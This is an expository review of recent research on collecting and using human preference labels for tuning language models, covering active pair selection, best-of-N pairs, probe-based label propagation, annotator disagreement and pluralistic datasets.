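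The team tested this by giving DPO a drift penalty calculated on fresh unlabelled responses. The combined method, HyPO, beat DPO at summarising Reddit posts and on AlpacaEval 2. Fresh responses can therefore help even when nobody labels them. The DeepMind team's offline RLHF already has this benefit, because only its labelled responses come from the old model.

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, explain what fresh labels add. Each round of training moves the model closer to the ideal one, so its next responses cover the ideal model's responses better, and labels on them are more informative. Leaving out constants and smaller factors, the number of labels needed is:

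fixed data: C / δ²

fresh data: R² / δ² or C × log(R / δ), whichever is larger

C describes the starting model's coverage, and a higher value means worse coverage. R limits how far the ideal parameters can be from the starting ones, and δ is the error the developer will accept. If C is 1,000, R is 5 and δ is 0.1, the formulas give 100,000 labels for fixed data and about 3,900 for fresh data.

The result for fixed data covers a worst case, in which the starting model is built to be unhelpful. Both results assume a much simpler model than a real one. The first batch also needs roughly C labels, because fresh data can't help until the starting model has produced some good responses. Kim and colleagues suggest collecting more labels early, when coverage is poor, and late, when precision matters, with fewer in between.

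### Choosing among 30 models' responses

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) tested nine rules for selecting responses in one system. For each of about 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts, 30 open models wrote a response. A reward model with several small networks estimated the quality of each response and how uncertain that estimate was, then the rule being tested picked two responses for labelling. A large language model labelled each pair, and the reward model trained on each new batch of labels before the next selection.

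The team then tuned an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model with DPO on each finished dataset and separately trained a new reward model. The table shows gains in percentage points over the starting model. The average covers school maths, instruction following, truthfulness and AlpacaEval 2, and RewardBench 2 tests reward models.

| Rule | Pair selected | Responses judged per prompt | Average gain | AlpacaEval 2 | RewardBench 2 |
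|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two | 2 | +4.6 | +7.7 | +27.8 |
| UltraFeedback | Best of four and a random other | 4 | +3.6 | +7.2 | +28.7 |
| MaxMin | Best and worst of 30 | 30 | +11.1 | +28.9 | +31.8 |
| DeltaQwen | Large Qwen 3 model's response over a tiny one's | 0 | +13.7 | +31.6 | +10.0 |
| InfoMax | Most uncertain outcome | 2 | +1.6 | +2.0 | +29.7 |
| DTS | Two that are probably good | 2 | +2.3 | +3.7 | +22.4 |
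| MaxMinLCB | Probable best and its strongest rival | 2 | +1.6 | +2.7 | +23.0 |
| DRTS | Probably good and probably bad | 2 | +12.7 | +25.9 | +31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | Largest plausible gap in quality | 2 | +12.0 | +28.1 | +33.9 |

DRTS and DeltaUCB are the team's own rules. DRTS draws a random reward for each response from its range of likely values and picks the response with the highest draw, then draws again and picks the response with the lowest. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest difference between an optimistic estimate of one response's reward and a pessimistic estimate of the other's.

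DPO on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by either rule gave better results than DPO on 60,000 pairs chosen at random, by the UltraFeedback rule, or by one of the three rules that did worst on average. The saving in labels was much smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match training on the full dataset without active selection.

DeltaQwen had the highest average only because of AlpacaEval 2. On the other three benchmarks, DRTS gained 8.3 points on average and DeltaQwen 7.7, a difference too small to count by the team's threshold. The reward model trained on DeltaQwen's pairs was far worse than one trained on random pairs. DeltaQwen also lost its advantage with two alternatives to DPO, while DRTS and DeltaUCB remained among the best methods.

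Still, DeltaQwen uses no labels, so much of DPO's benefit on common tasks may come simply from pairing a strong model's response with a weak one's. DTS and MaxMinLCB found good responses but paired them with other good ones, and the tuned models improved very little, so quality alone was not enough. This fits the evidence that clear comparisons help, although Pan and colleagues found that the quality of the chosen response mattered much more than the gap between the two responses.

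InfoMax did badly here even though it uses nearly the same idea as the DeepMind method, which may be because the two systems use their labels differently. Melikidze and colleagues trained the language model directly on the selected pairs, so it learned to imitate whichever responses won uncertain comparisons. The DeepMind method uses uncertain pairs to train the reward model, which then picks good and bad responses for the language model. InfoMax's reward-model score was slightly better than random selection's.

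The selected pairs take far more computation to produce than a random pair. The team generated 30 responses to every prompt and had the judge score all of them in advance to make the comparisons easier. A developer using DRTS or DeltaUCB would need to label only two responses per prompt but would still have to generate the rest.

### Choosing every pair in advance

Companies often send annotators one large batch of comparisons, which rules out updating the selection after each label. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, therefore ask which pairs to label when no labels exist yet. They look for the selection of pairs, D, with the lowest value of:

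trace( I × Σ_D⁻¹ )

The matrices I and Σ_D describe directions in which the model's parameters could change. For each direction, I measures how strongly a change affects what the model writes, and Σ_D measures how much the selected pairs reveal about that direction. When the directions are independent, the trace divides the first quantity by the second for each direction and adds up the results, so a selection scores badly if it reveals little about a direction that strongly affects the model's writing.

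Suppose there are only two directions, with importances of 4 and 1, and each label gives information about one of them. Splitting the labels evenly gives a total of 4/0.5 + 1/0.5 = 10. Giving two-thirds of the labels to the more important direction lowers the total to 6 + 3 = 9, the minimum. Giving that direction all the labels makes the total infinite, because the other direction remains unknown.

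The team proves that this quantity limits results in both directions. With n labels, the DPO model's shortfall from the ideal model is, with high probability, at most:

constant × trace / n

No method using the same selection can have an average shortfall below:

β × average trace / (2n)

β is DPO's usual setting, and the averages are over possible ideal models. In these bounds, halving the trace is worth as much as doubling the number of labels. The exact trace depends on the ideal model, which nobody knows in advance, but the starting model's parameters give a selection that is provably almost as good if the two models are close.

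In simulations with known rewards, this practical version did nearly as well as the ideal selection. It also did better in language-model tests, but only against arbitrary selection, which is a weak baseline. For film reviews, the team chose 175 comparisons for GPT-2-large, either from 1,000 prompts or from eight responses to each of 175 prompts. The tuned model wrote more positive reviews for the same amount of drift than with an arbitrary selection. On HH-RLHF, they selected 50% or 60% of 160,800 existing pairs and again beat an arbitrary selection of the same size. This second experiment tests dropping data from a large collection, since HH-RLHF has only one pair per prompt and even the smaller selection has about 80,000 labels.

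Lin, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveDPO*, use a similar idea over several rounds. In each round, the current model writes three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which makes 3,000 pairs. The method picks 50 of them for labelling, trains the model with DPO, and starts again. A pair's priority is:

priority = √( gᵀ V⁻¹ g )

Here g is the difference between the two responses' gradients, and V accumulates the values of g for pairs already selected. A pair gets high priority if learning from it would change the model in a direction that earlier labels did not cover. V also changes after each pick within a round, which keeps the 50 pairs from resembling one another. Unlike the trace, this formula does not account for how much each direction affects the model's output.

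Lin, Verma and colleagues tested the method on summaries and long answers to questions, using three models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. It led to higher average rewards than random selection and two earlier methods, but for summaries with Llama-2-7B the differences had nearly disappeared by the last round. For each task, one public reward model both labelled the pairs and scored the results on only 100 prompts.

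Another of their experiments shows why the selection should depend on the model. They gave two copies of Gemma-2B different SFT data, then trained each on the same three preference datasets. The dataset that produced the highest win rate for one copy produced the lowest for the other.

Han and colleagues compared the two methods in a simulation with 200 prompts and 16 responses to each. Their method left the model 58% to 61% closer to the ideal than ActiveDPO did. But they ran ActiveDPO in a single batch, without the fresh responses and repeated updates it was designed for.

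### Best-of-N pairs when labels are scarce

A simpler way to use extra responses is to sample N, find the best, and pair it with the worst or with a random other one. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, work out how N affects the reward model. When the rejected response is an independent random sample, the learned reward gap between responses A and B is:

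gap = N × log( F(A) / F(B) ) + a remainder that stays bounded as N grows

F is the share of sampled responses that a given response matches or beats. If F is 90% for A and 60% for B, each additional candidate adds about 0.4 to the gap. The reward model still ranks responses correctly, but the gap depends on N as well as on how strongly annotators prefer A.

Larger gaps make the ranking easier to learn from a few labels. But nearly every pair then includes one of the very best responses, so the data contain few comparisons between middling ones. Pukdee and colleagues therefore recommend a large N when labels are scarce and a small N when they are plentiful.

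Their simulations show both effects. With few pairs, larger values of N gave better accuracy. From 8,192 pairs onwards, N = 2 did at least as well, and with 131,072 pairs it was up to 10 points more accurate than N = 8. On UltraFeedback prompts, 2,048 pairs with N = 16 produced the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N = 2. A large N never became less accurate than a small one in that test, perhaps because the test pairs depended less on middling comparisons.

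However, the fourfold saving is in training pairs, not in the annotators' work. An annotator who compares two responses at a time needs 15 comparisons to find the best of 16. (The paper gives log₂ N, or four, but that is the number of knockout rounds, not comparisons.) The smaller dataset would therefore take about 31,000 comparisons, and the larger one 8,192. A large N saves effort only if annotators can pick the best of many at a glance, as they might with images.

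The candidates' quality also needs to suit the task. Pukdee and colleagues show that the gap between two responses grows faster with N when more of the candidates fall between them. On a safety dataset, adding low-scoring candidates improved the reward model's accuracy, while adding high-scoring ones reduced it substantially. A pool of excellent, harmless answers does little to help a reward model separate harmful responses from acceptable ones.

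### Stretching 500 labels over 50,000 pairs

Another option is to label a few pairs and let a program label the rest. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (Galatolo and Beloucif, 2026) starts with 500 labelled pairs and records the language model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing each response. A linear probe, a weighted sum of those numbers, is trained to distinguish chosen responses from rejected ones. The probe then labels up to 50,000 further pairs for ordinary preference tuning.

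On HH-RLHF, the probe's labels matched the originals 57% to 62% of the time, though human annotators agree with each other on only about 63% of pairs. To measure how useful the extra labels were, the researchers compared DPO on the 50,000 probe labels with DPO on increasing numbers of original labels. The table shows the percentage of 500 comparisons that the probe-trained model won and lost, with ties left out.

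| Model | Against 500 original labels | Against 1,000 | Against 2,500 | Against 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 47 / 29 | 47 / 41 | 35 / 56 | 36 / 57 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 38 / 38 | 33 / 39 | 30 / 56 | 26 / 66 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 41 / 30 | 40 / 34 | 33 / 51 | 27 / 62 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 34 / 30 | 36 / 30 | 30 / 43 | 27 / 59 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 28 / 30 | 29 / 27 | 15 / 47 | 13 / 60 |

With 500 original labels on each side, the probe clearly helped two of the five models, and the results for the other three were inconclusive. The crossover lies between 1,000 and 2,500 original labels for every model except Gemma, where the probe was already behind at 1,000. At best, then, the method makes 500 labels as useful as 1,000 to 2,500.

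A rough calculation gives a similar answer. If labels are right with probability q and the errors are random, each label is worth about (2q − 1)² of a correct one. At 60% accuracy that is 0.04, so 50,000 probe labels are worth about 2,000 originals. The match is partly luck, because a probe's errors are systematic and don't cancel as random ones do.

Galatolo and Beloucif report much better results with IPO, a variant of DPO with a different loss. On HH-RLHF, some IPO models trained on probe labels beat those trained on all 50,000 original labels. But on both UltraFeedback and Nectar, another public dataset, all five IPO models trained on probe labels did worse than models trained on random labels, which makes it hard to credit the probe for the better results.

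The alternative is to ask the language model which response is better. Qwen 3 0.6B was no better than chance at this, while a probe on its activations matched 62% of UltraFeedback's labels. Qwen 3 14B matched 71% of them when asked, but only 47% of the labels in HH-RLHF. A probe is therefore most useful with a small model, or when the model's answers don't match the annotators' labels.

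## When annotators disagree

Annotators will disagree about some pairs, however the developer chooses them. Developers usually take the majority's choice or drop the contested pairs. This makes sense if the dissenters made mistakes, but less so if annotators want different things or had no real preference.

### Two datasets with every label kept

Most public datasets give one label per pair, which hides any disagreement between annotators. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) released the individual labels behind two of these datasets. In MultiPref, four annotators judged each of 10,000 pairs and could call a tie or rate one response slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored both responses from 1 to 5, and the difference between an annotator's two scores serves as a preference. This release of HelpSteer2 has 12,000 pairs, including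 about 2,000 that Nvidia had left out of the original because annotators disagreed so much.

The team called a pair diverging if annotators favoured different responses, unless every annotator had only a slight preference or none. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverge. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2. Strong disagreement, with a significant preference on each side, occurred in about 15% of the MultiPref pairs and 12% of the HelpSteer2 pairs set aside for testing.

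The amount of disagreement also depends on how ties are counted. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five annotators judged 120 pairs, and in 63% of their disagreements one annotator called a tie while another picked a side. When two annotators both picked a side, they usually picked the same one.

To find out why preferences diverged, Zhang's team read samples from both datasets and sorted the causes into ten categories:

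| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
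| Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |

Disagreement over a pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%. In one example, a user asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and one response has 356 words while the other has 53. In another, the user tells the model to pretend to be a database server. One response describes what such a server does, and the other shows a command line and waits for input.

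Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual taste, not mistakes. But they inferred the causes from the texts, without asking the annotators. Two responses nearly always differ in length, so a reader looking for an explanation will often settle on length, even if it wasn't the cause. Their list of causes also has no category for an annotator who wasn't paying attention.

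### Why pooled labels hide the reason

Suppose 60% of people always prefer response A and 40% always prefer response B. The Bradley-Terry model fits these labels with a reward gap of log(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.405. Now suppose instead that each person picks A 60% of the time. The labels still favour A by 60 to 40, so the reward gap is the same. But a model that always writes A gives 40% of its users the answer they like less in the first case, whereas in the second it gives everyone the answer they pick more often.

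A 60/40 split between two responses can arise because 60% of annotators always prefer one and 40% always prefer the other, or because every annotator has a 60% chance of choosing the first response each time they are asked. Hiring more annotators to label the pair once each doesn't help distinguish these cases, since two randomly chosen people agree 52% of the time in both (0.6² + 0.4²). Asking the same people again does, because everyone repeats their answer in the first case and only 52% do in the second.

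### How reward models score contested pairs

Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on either the majority label for each pair or every individual label. The table shows the probability each model assigned to its higher-scoring response winning, averaged over 500 new MultiPref pairs.

| What the annotators did | Trained on majority labels | Trained on all labels |
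|---|---|---|
| Agreed on a winner | 79% | 67% |
| Mostly called it a tie | 66% | 58% |
| Disagreed | 80% | 66% |
| Disagreed strongly | 82% | 69% |

Both models were about as confident on contested pairs as on pairs with a clear winner. Training on every label lowered the model's confidence on both kinds of pair. It evidently learned that people often disagree, but not which pairs they disagree about. On HelpSteer2, the models were only slightly less confident on contested pairs.

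Language models used as judges have the same problem. On MultiPref, the judge picked a winner in 73% of pairs where annotators agreed and 74% of pairs where they disagreed. When annotators disagreed about whether to refuse a request, the judge favoured the response that complied in 68% of pairs and the refusal in 18%. A developer who tunes a model to refuse in such cases will therefore see the model's win rate fall, even though many annotators share the developer's view.

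### What a pooled reward model ranks highest

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is missing from the data, such as who the annotator was or how they read the instructions. They prove that a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule. A response's Borda count is its average chance of beating another response. The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair of responses is equally common.

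Borda count can differ from average reward because it largely ignores how strongly people feel. In an example from Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, three groups of equal size have different tastes in summaries:

| Summary | Reward for group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average reward | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 | 42% |
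| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 67% |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 | 42% |

The Borda counts here assume that people always pick the summary they prefer. The medium summary beats the short one in groups 1 and 3 and the long one in groups 2 and 3, so it wins, although nobody likes it much and its average reward is the lowest. If people choose with Bradley-Terry noise, they follow their strong preferences more consistently than their weak ones, and the medium summary's lead shrinks to 50.3% against 49.8%.

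Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college adviser chatbot whose users mostly come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Under Borda count, their mild preference outvotes the few students for whom the information matters a great deal. Average reward would fix this, but it would also give more power to anyone with extreme preferences, so Borda count isn't always the worse rule. The two rules agree when hidden context scatters the rewards of every response in the same way. When they disagree, no method can reliably recover the average reward from anonymous comparisons, however many there are.

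The Borda count also depends on which other responses are in the dataset. Shirali and colleagues prove that DPO favours responses in the same order, relative to the reference model, and give an example with two equal groups and three responses:

| Response | Reward for group 1 | Group 2 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| B | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 |

C is everyone's second choice. If C makes up 2% of the responses in the data, with A and B sharing the rest equally, DPO ranks B first. If C makes up 4%, DPO ranks A first. The annotators' preferences are the same in both cases, and more data of the same kind would not correct the result. A dataset builder can therefore affect which side of a dispute wins by changing how often a third answer appears.

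Pooled data contain a faint sign of mixed preferences when there are three or more responses. In this example, A beats C in 57.5% of comparisons and B beats C in 52.0%. From those figures, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that A will beat B about 55% of the time, but A wins 49.8%. Shen, Yao and colleagues, in *MiCRo*, prove that a single Bradley-Terry model always has some error of this kind when the population consists of different subgroups. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, therefore argue that three-way preferences are necessary, not just preferences between two responses.

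Shirali's team makes a less demanding suggestion: link each label to another from the same person. The linked labels can be used to estimate how much rewards vary between people, and so to partially correct DPO. Full correction is much harder. The team found a loss that leads to the best model for the average reward if every type of user labels every pair, but it learns only from pairs on which all the types agree. They also proved that no loss with this guarantee can learn from the other pairs.

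### Reward models that predict a range

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which a reward model predicts a range of scores for each response. In one version, the range is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation s:

P(A over B) = Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √( s_A² + s_B² ) )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which is similar in shape to σ. If 60% of labels favour A, the fraction inside Φ must be about 0.25. The means could be 1 apart with a combined spread of 4, or 0.1 apart with a combined spread of 0.4. The labels for one pair fit both cases, so the model has to learn the spread from many comparisons of similar responses. Even then, the spread includes ordinary noise as well as real differences between people.

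The team tested the method on HH-RLHF, where annotators judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The reward models trained on both parts were not told which rule applied to each pair. The text could explain 0.89 of the variation in reward for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two combined, so the method had detected that information was missing.

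Using the spread can also make a reward model more cautious. The team tested reward models on pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers. A standard reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful response 25.1% of the time. Another version predicts a probability for each of several possible scores. When it judged each response by the bottom 1% of its predicted range, it preferred the harmful one 13.4% of the time. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, against 68.2% for the standard model. The test covered only the reward models' choices, not the behaviour of a language model tuned with them.

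Real disagreement between annotators is harder to detect than a conflict between two sets of instructions. Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models could rank contested pairs above uncontested ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

| Reward model | Detects disagreement: MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | Picks the preferred response: MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
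| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 0.46 | 0.48 | 66% | 68% |
| Siththaranjan and colleagues' bell curves | 0.55 | 0.57 | 53% | 57% |
| Zhang and colleagues' bell curves | 0.62 | 0.58 | 66% | 68% |
| Prediction of all the 1-to-5 scores | not tested | 0.65 | not tested | 66% |

For Bradley-Terry models, the team treated a small reward gap as a sign of disagreement. This method fails partly because genuine ties also produce small gaps.

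Zhang and colleagues' version is trained on all the annotators' labels, including ties and strength of preference. A difference in score of less than 0.5 counts as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one. If A's mean score is 1 higher than B's and the difference in score has a standard deviation of 1, the model predicts that 31% of annotators will significantly prefer A and fewer than 1% will significantly prefer B. For a pair that really divides annotators, with a standard deviation of 3, the predictions are 43% and 20%.

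This adds information without reducing accuracy. But even with the best score, 0.65, the model orders about a third of these comparisons wrongly, so a developer couldn't rely on it to find contested pairs.

### The case for treating disagreement as error

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) provides some of the best evidence that minority labels are often wrong. It describes using two reward models to check existing labels, keeping those the models support and reversing those they contradict. Human reviewers agreed with 86% of the decisions to keep a label and 92% of the reversals, but with only about 60% of the reversals when a single older reward model did the checking. A good filter can therefore find labels that are plainly wrong, and training on them is hardly a way to respect minority views.

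Annotators also often disagree with domain experts. Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024) found in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* that scores from human annotators matched the experts' about 70% of the time, and scores from AI annotators about 64%. If the experts are right, many dissenting labels are mistakes.

Removing careless annotators can also improve the tuned model. In *Users as Annotators* (2025), dropping the fifth of users who seemed least attentive raised the average reward after DPO by more than 10% and the win rate by roughly 5%, despite the smaller dataset. But the users were simulated, and a reward model defined what an attentive user would choose. The experiment therefore shows that filtering works when disagreement is error, but doesn't test whether real annotators disagree for that reason. KTO is expected to tolerate noisy labels, but this too helps only if the disagreement is noise.

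### The case for keeping it

Differences in taste are a likely reason that annotators disagree more about some subjects than others. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs and agreed unanimously on 57.8%. Agreement beyond chance was 0.50 for law and regulation and 0.48 for science and technology, but 0.37 for daily life and 0.35 for the arts. All the experts came from the same pool of 16, so if carelessness were the main cause, agreement should have been similar across subjects. However, mistakes may be easier to avoid when an answer can be checked.

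Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, survey research that treats disagreement as part of what a model should learn. Some researchers want a model to cover the range of views that people hold, some want it to follow a particular view on request, and some want it to give each answer as often as people do. Wu and Bodhwani also warn against judging success by the overall average. Suppose two groups are equally large, and 80% of the first and 20% of the second choose A. A model that predicts 20% for the first and 80% for the second is off by 60 points for each group, but still gets the overall 50% right. Detecting this error requires data that record who gave each label, as datasets built from varied populations do.

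Several answers can also be acceptable to the same person. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to judge responses to 107 prompts on topics where culture, religion, language or region might matter. Each prompt went to three participants, who marked each of its three responses as acceptable or not and gave a short reason. For example, a question about the year of Malaysia's independence can have the answer 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

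For 85 prompts (79%), at least two responses were each acceptable to two or more of the three participants. A dataset that keeps only the most popular response to each prompt would discard the other acceptable ones and make the first response look much stronger than it was. The first response was the most popular for 57 prompts, the second for 36 and the third for 14, but a majority accepted them for 79, 80 and 73 prompts respectively. Ties must be common with only three judges, so some of the first response's lead may come from how the team broke them.

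The 79% figure is close to what chance would produce. Participants accepted 65% of all the responses they saw. If each judgement had been random and independent, with a 65% chance of acceptance, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more majority-approved responses. The result shows that acceptable answers are common and that picking one winner discards the others. Participants' written reasons offer some support for the idea that they shared distinct cultural viewpoints, but the 79% figure does not. The team did not train a model on the data.

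### The case that there was no preference

Both of these arguments assume that annotators had preferences before anyone asked. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question this assumption in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that many people answer questions they have no opinion on, then answer differently a few months later. People also form preferences on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. For example, patients make different choices when told that 90% survive a treatment than when told that 10% die.

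When the same person in PRISM scored responses to nearly identical prompts out of 100, 20% of the pairs of scores were at least 15 points apart. In the 44 such cases where both the prompt and the response were identical, the scores differed by 35 points on average. One person gave the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

Ghafouri's team classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, meaning there was no preference to measure, and 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. In four, the person seemed to have misread something, and one looked like a genuine but unsettled opinion. These categories are the researchers' interpretations of the content. PRISM participants score several responses side by side, so the same greeting may have looked better next to a poor alternative than next to a good one. In that case, a person's scores could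 change while their ranking of the responses stayed the same.

The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful different prompts are. When two prompts had the same meaning but different wording, 17% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor's safety systems a harm score of 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

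Inconsistent annotators also rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average. Removing the most inconsistent ones reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that the inconsistency is not random noise that averages out. Part of the pattern may come from the scale, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The team acknowledges that nobody has yet shown whether such filtering produces better reward models.

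### Asking the same person twice

Having the same annotators rate the same pairs again would help to choose between these explanations. If they repeat their own choices but differ from each other, the disagreement reflects stable differences between them. If they often contradict themselves, it is at least partly noise.

The little evidence available for preference pairs suggests a lot of noise. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated comparisons after three days and picked the same side in 68% of 75 cases. They did so in 17 of the 29 cases where their original preference had been slight, which is hardly better than chance, and in 34 of the other 46.

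Someone who picks their usual favourite 80% of the time will repeat a choice 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Two such people with the same favourites would also agree 68% of the time. OpenAI's annotators agreed with each other on about 73% of pairs, so inconsistent choices alone could explain their disagreements, without any difference in taste. But with 75 comparisons, the margin of error is about 11 points, and choices about how a chatbot uses personal memories may be less stable than most.

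On other tasks, people can be much more consistent with themselves than with each other. In an experiment reported in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were. Their ratings were highly stable when they saw the same pair again much later, in the opposite order. Agreement between annotators was much weaker, at 0.37 for overall similarity and 0.33 for meaning, where 1 is perfect agreement. The annotators apparently had settled but different ideas of what similarity means.

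Even stable differences between annotators may not be differences in values. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical. Each will be consistent, but clearer instructions might remove the disagreement. When annotators contradict themselves, repeating the question alone can't show whether they were careless or had no preference. Attention checks and a "no preference" option would help distinguish the two.

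Repeating every comparison would double the cost, but a sample is enough to estimate how consistent annotators are. With 400 repeated comparisons, the margin of error would be about five percentage points.

### What filtering contested pairs costs

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested filtering most directly in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate, on a five-point scale, the toxicity of 1,761 responses to prompts about gender. About three people rated each response, and their ratings differed for roughly 85% of the responses. The team then trained seven models with DPO on five versions of the data and used GPT-4o-mini to score the toxicity of the models' responses.

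| Treatment of disagreement | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Take the majority's rating | −0.158 |
| Use one person's rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Keeping only unanimous ratings lost most of the benefit, partly because it discards about 85% of the responses. Keeping every rating, by contrast, provides around three training examples per response. But averaging, which leaves just one rating per response, worked nearly as well as keeping them all and much better than using one person's rating, which leaves the same amount of data. Averaging probably helps because it takes the minority rating into account. Two ratings of 1 and one of 4 average to 2, whereas a majority vote gives 1. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement is a useful signal, but their result also fits the view that it is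 noise, since averaging reduces noise too.

Filtering can also make the remaining labels look more certain than people are. Suppose opinion is split 60 to 40 on many pairs, and a developer keeps only those on which three annotators agree. About 28% of the pairs survive (0.6³ + 0.4³), and 77% of the survivors have the more popular label. The Bradley-Terry reward gap on them is 1.22, three times the true gap of 0.405. With four annotators, it would be four times the true gap. A reward model trained on such data would be overconfident about the questions that divide people, and a test set filtered in the same way would not reveal the overconfidence.

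Zhang and colleagues recommend removing divisive prompts from tests that use a language model as the judge. They used one of their reward models to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a test built from real requests. In 21 of them, one model had complied with a request that another refused, and WildBench's judge scored the complying response higher every time. Removing such prompts stops the test from rewarding one side of a dispute, but the test then can't measure how a model handles disputed requests.

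## Ratings from different groups of people

If annotators disagree because they want different things, a developer can recruit a wider range of people to record those differences, in the hope that the tuned model will suit a wider range of users. Adaptability is how well a model's answers fit a particular user or group, and it is separate from average quality. If half of users like long answers and half like short ones, improving the long answers raises average quality. But the model becomes more adaptable only if it also gives short answers to the people who want them.

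### Varied people, similar answers

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) tried to recruit widely for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, collecting 68,371 ratings from 1,500 people in 75 countries. Participants described their values and how they wanted an AI model to behave. They then talked to models about anything they liked, about their values, or about a controversial subject, and rated up to four models' responses to each opening message. The UK and US samples roughly matched census figures for age, ethnicity and gender, but the full sample leans White, Western and educated, and everyone in it spoke English.

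Recruiting varied raters helps little if the responses they choose between are all alike. Zhang and colleagues studied this problem using two dimensions from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and respect for authority, to secular-rational values, such as reason and individual choice. The other runs from survival values, such as economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as autonomy and diversity.

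Each of the 15,000 people in their survey saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts. Each prompt had four responses, of which three expressed different values and the fourth was a model's ordinary answer. Preferences varied widely within each of the five countries, but the two dimensions explained little of the variation between countries. For everyday prompts, then, recruiting different kinds of people within a country may add more variety than recruiting from more countries.

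The 21 models' answers varied much less. When a model wrote four responses to a prompt independently, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time on average, and at least one expressed survival values 30% of the time. Raising the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, did not reliably widen the range of values, since responses can differ in wording and still express the same values.

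### Asking for four different answers

Zhang and colleagues propose negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of answer in a set makes a second of that kind less likely. They asked a single model to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." Because the model writes all four together, it can avoid repeating itself. With this prompt, traditional values appeared in 60% of sets and survival values in 53%, although the prompt mentioned neither.

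To test whether this helps a model learn, the team took about 5,500 PRISM prompts and gave each one three sets of candidate responses. For each value, a GPT-4o judge chose the response in each set that best expressed it, as if the user cared about nothing else. The team then tuned a separate model for each value. The table shows how often the same judge found that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct expressed the value more strongly after SFT and DPO than before, with 50% meaning no change.

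| Value | Independent responses from one model | Original PRISM responses from 21 models | Four varied responses from one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 52.8% | 52.7% | 70.1% |
| Traditional | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Self-expression | 67.6% | 63.2% | 95.8% |
| Survival | 50.9% | 61.6% | 80.8% |

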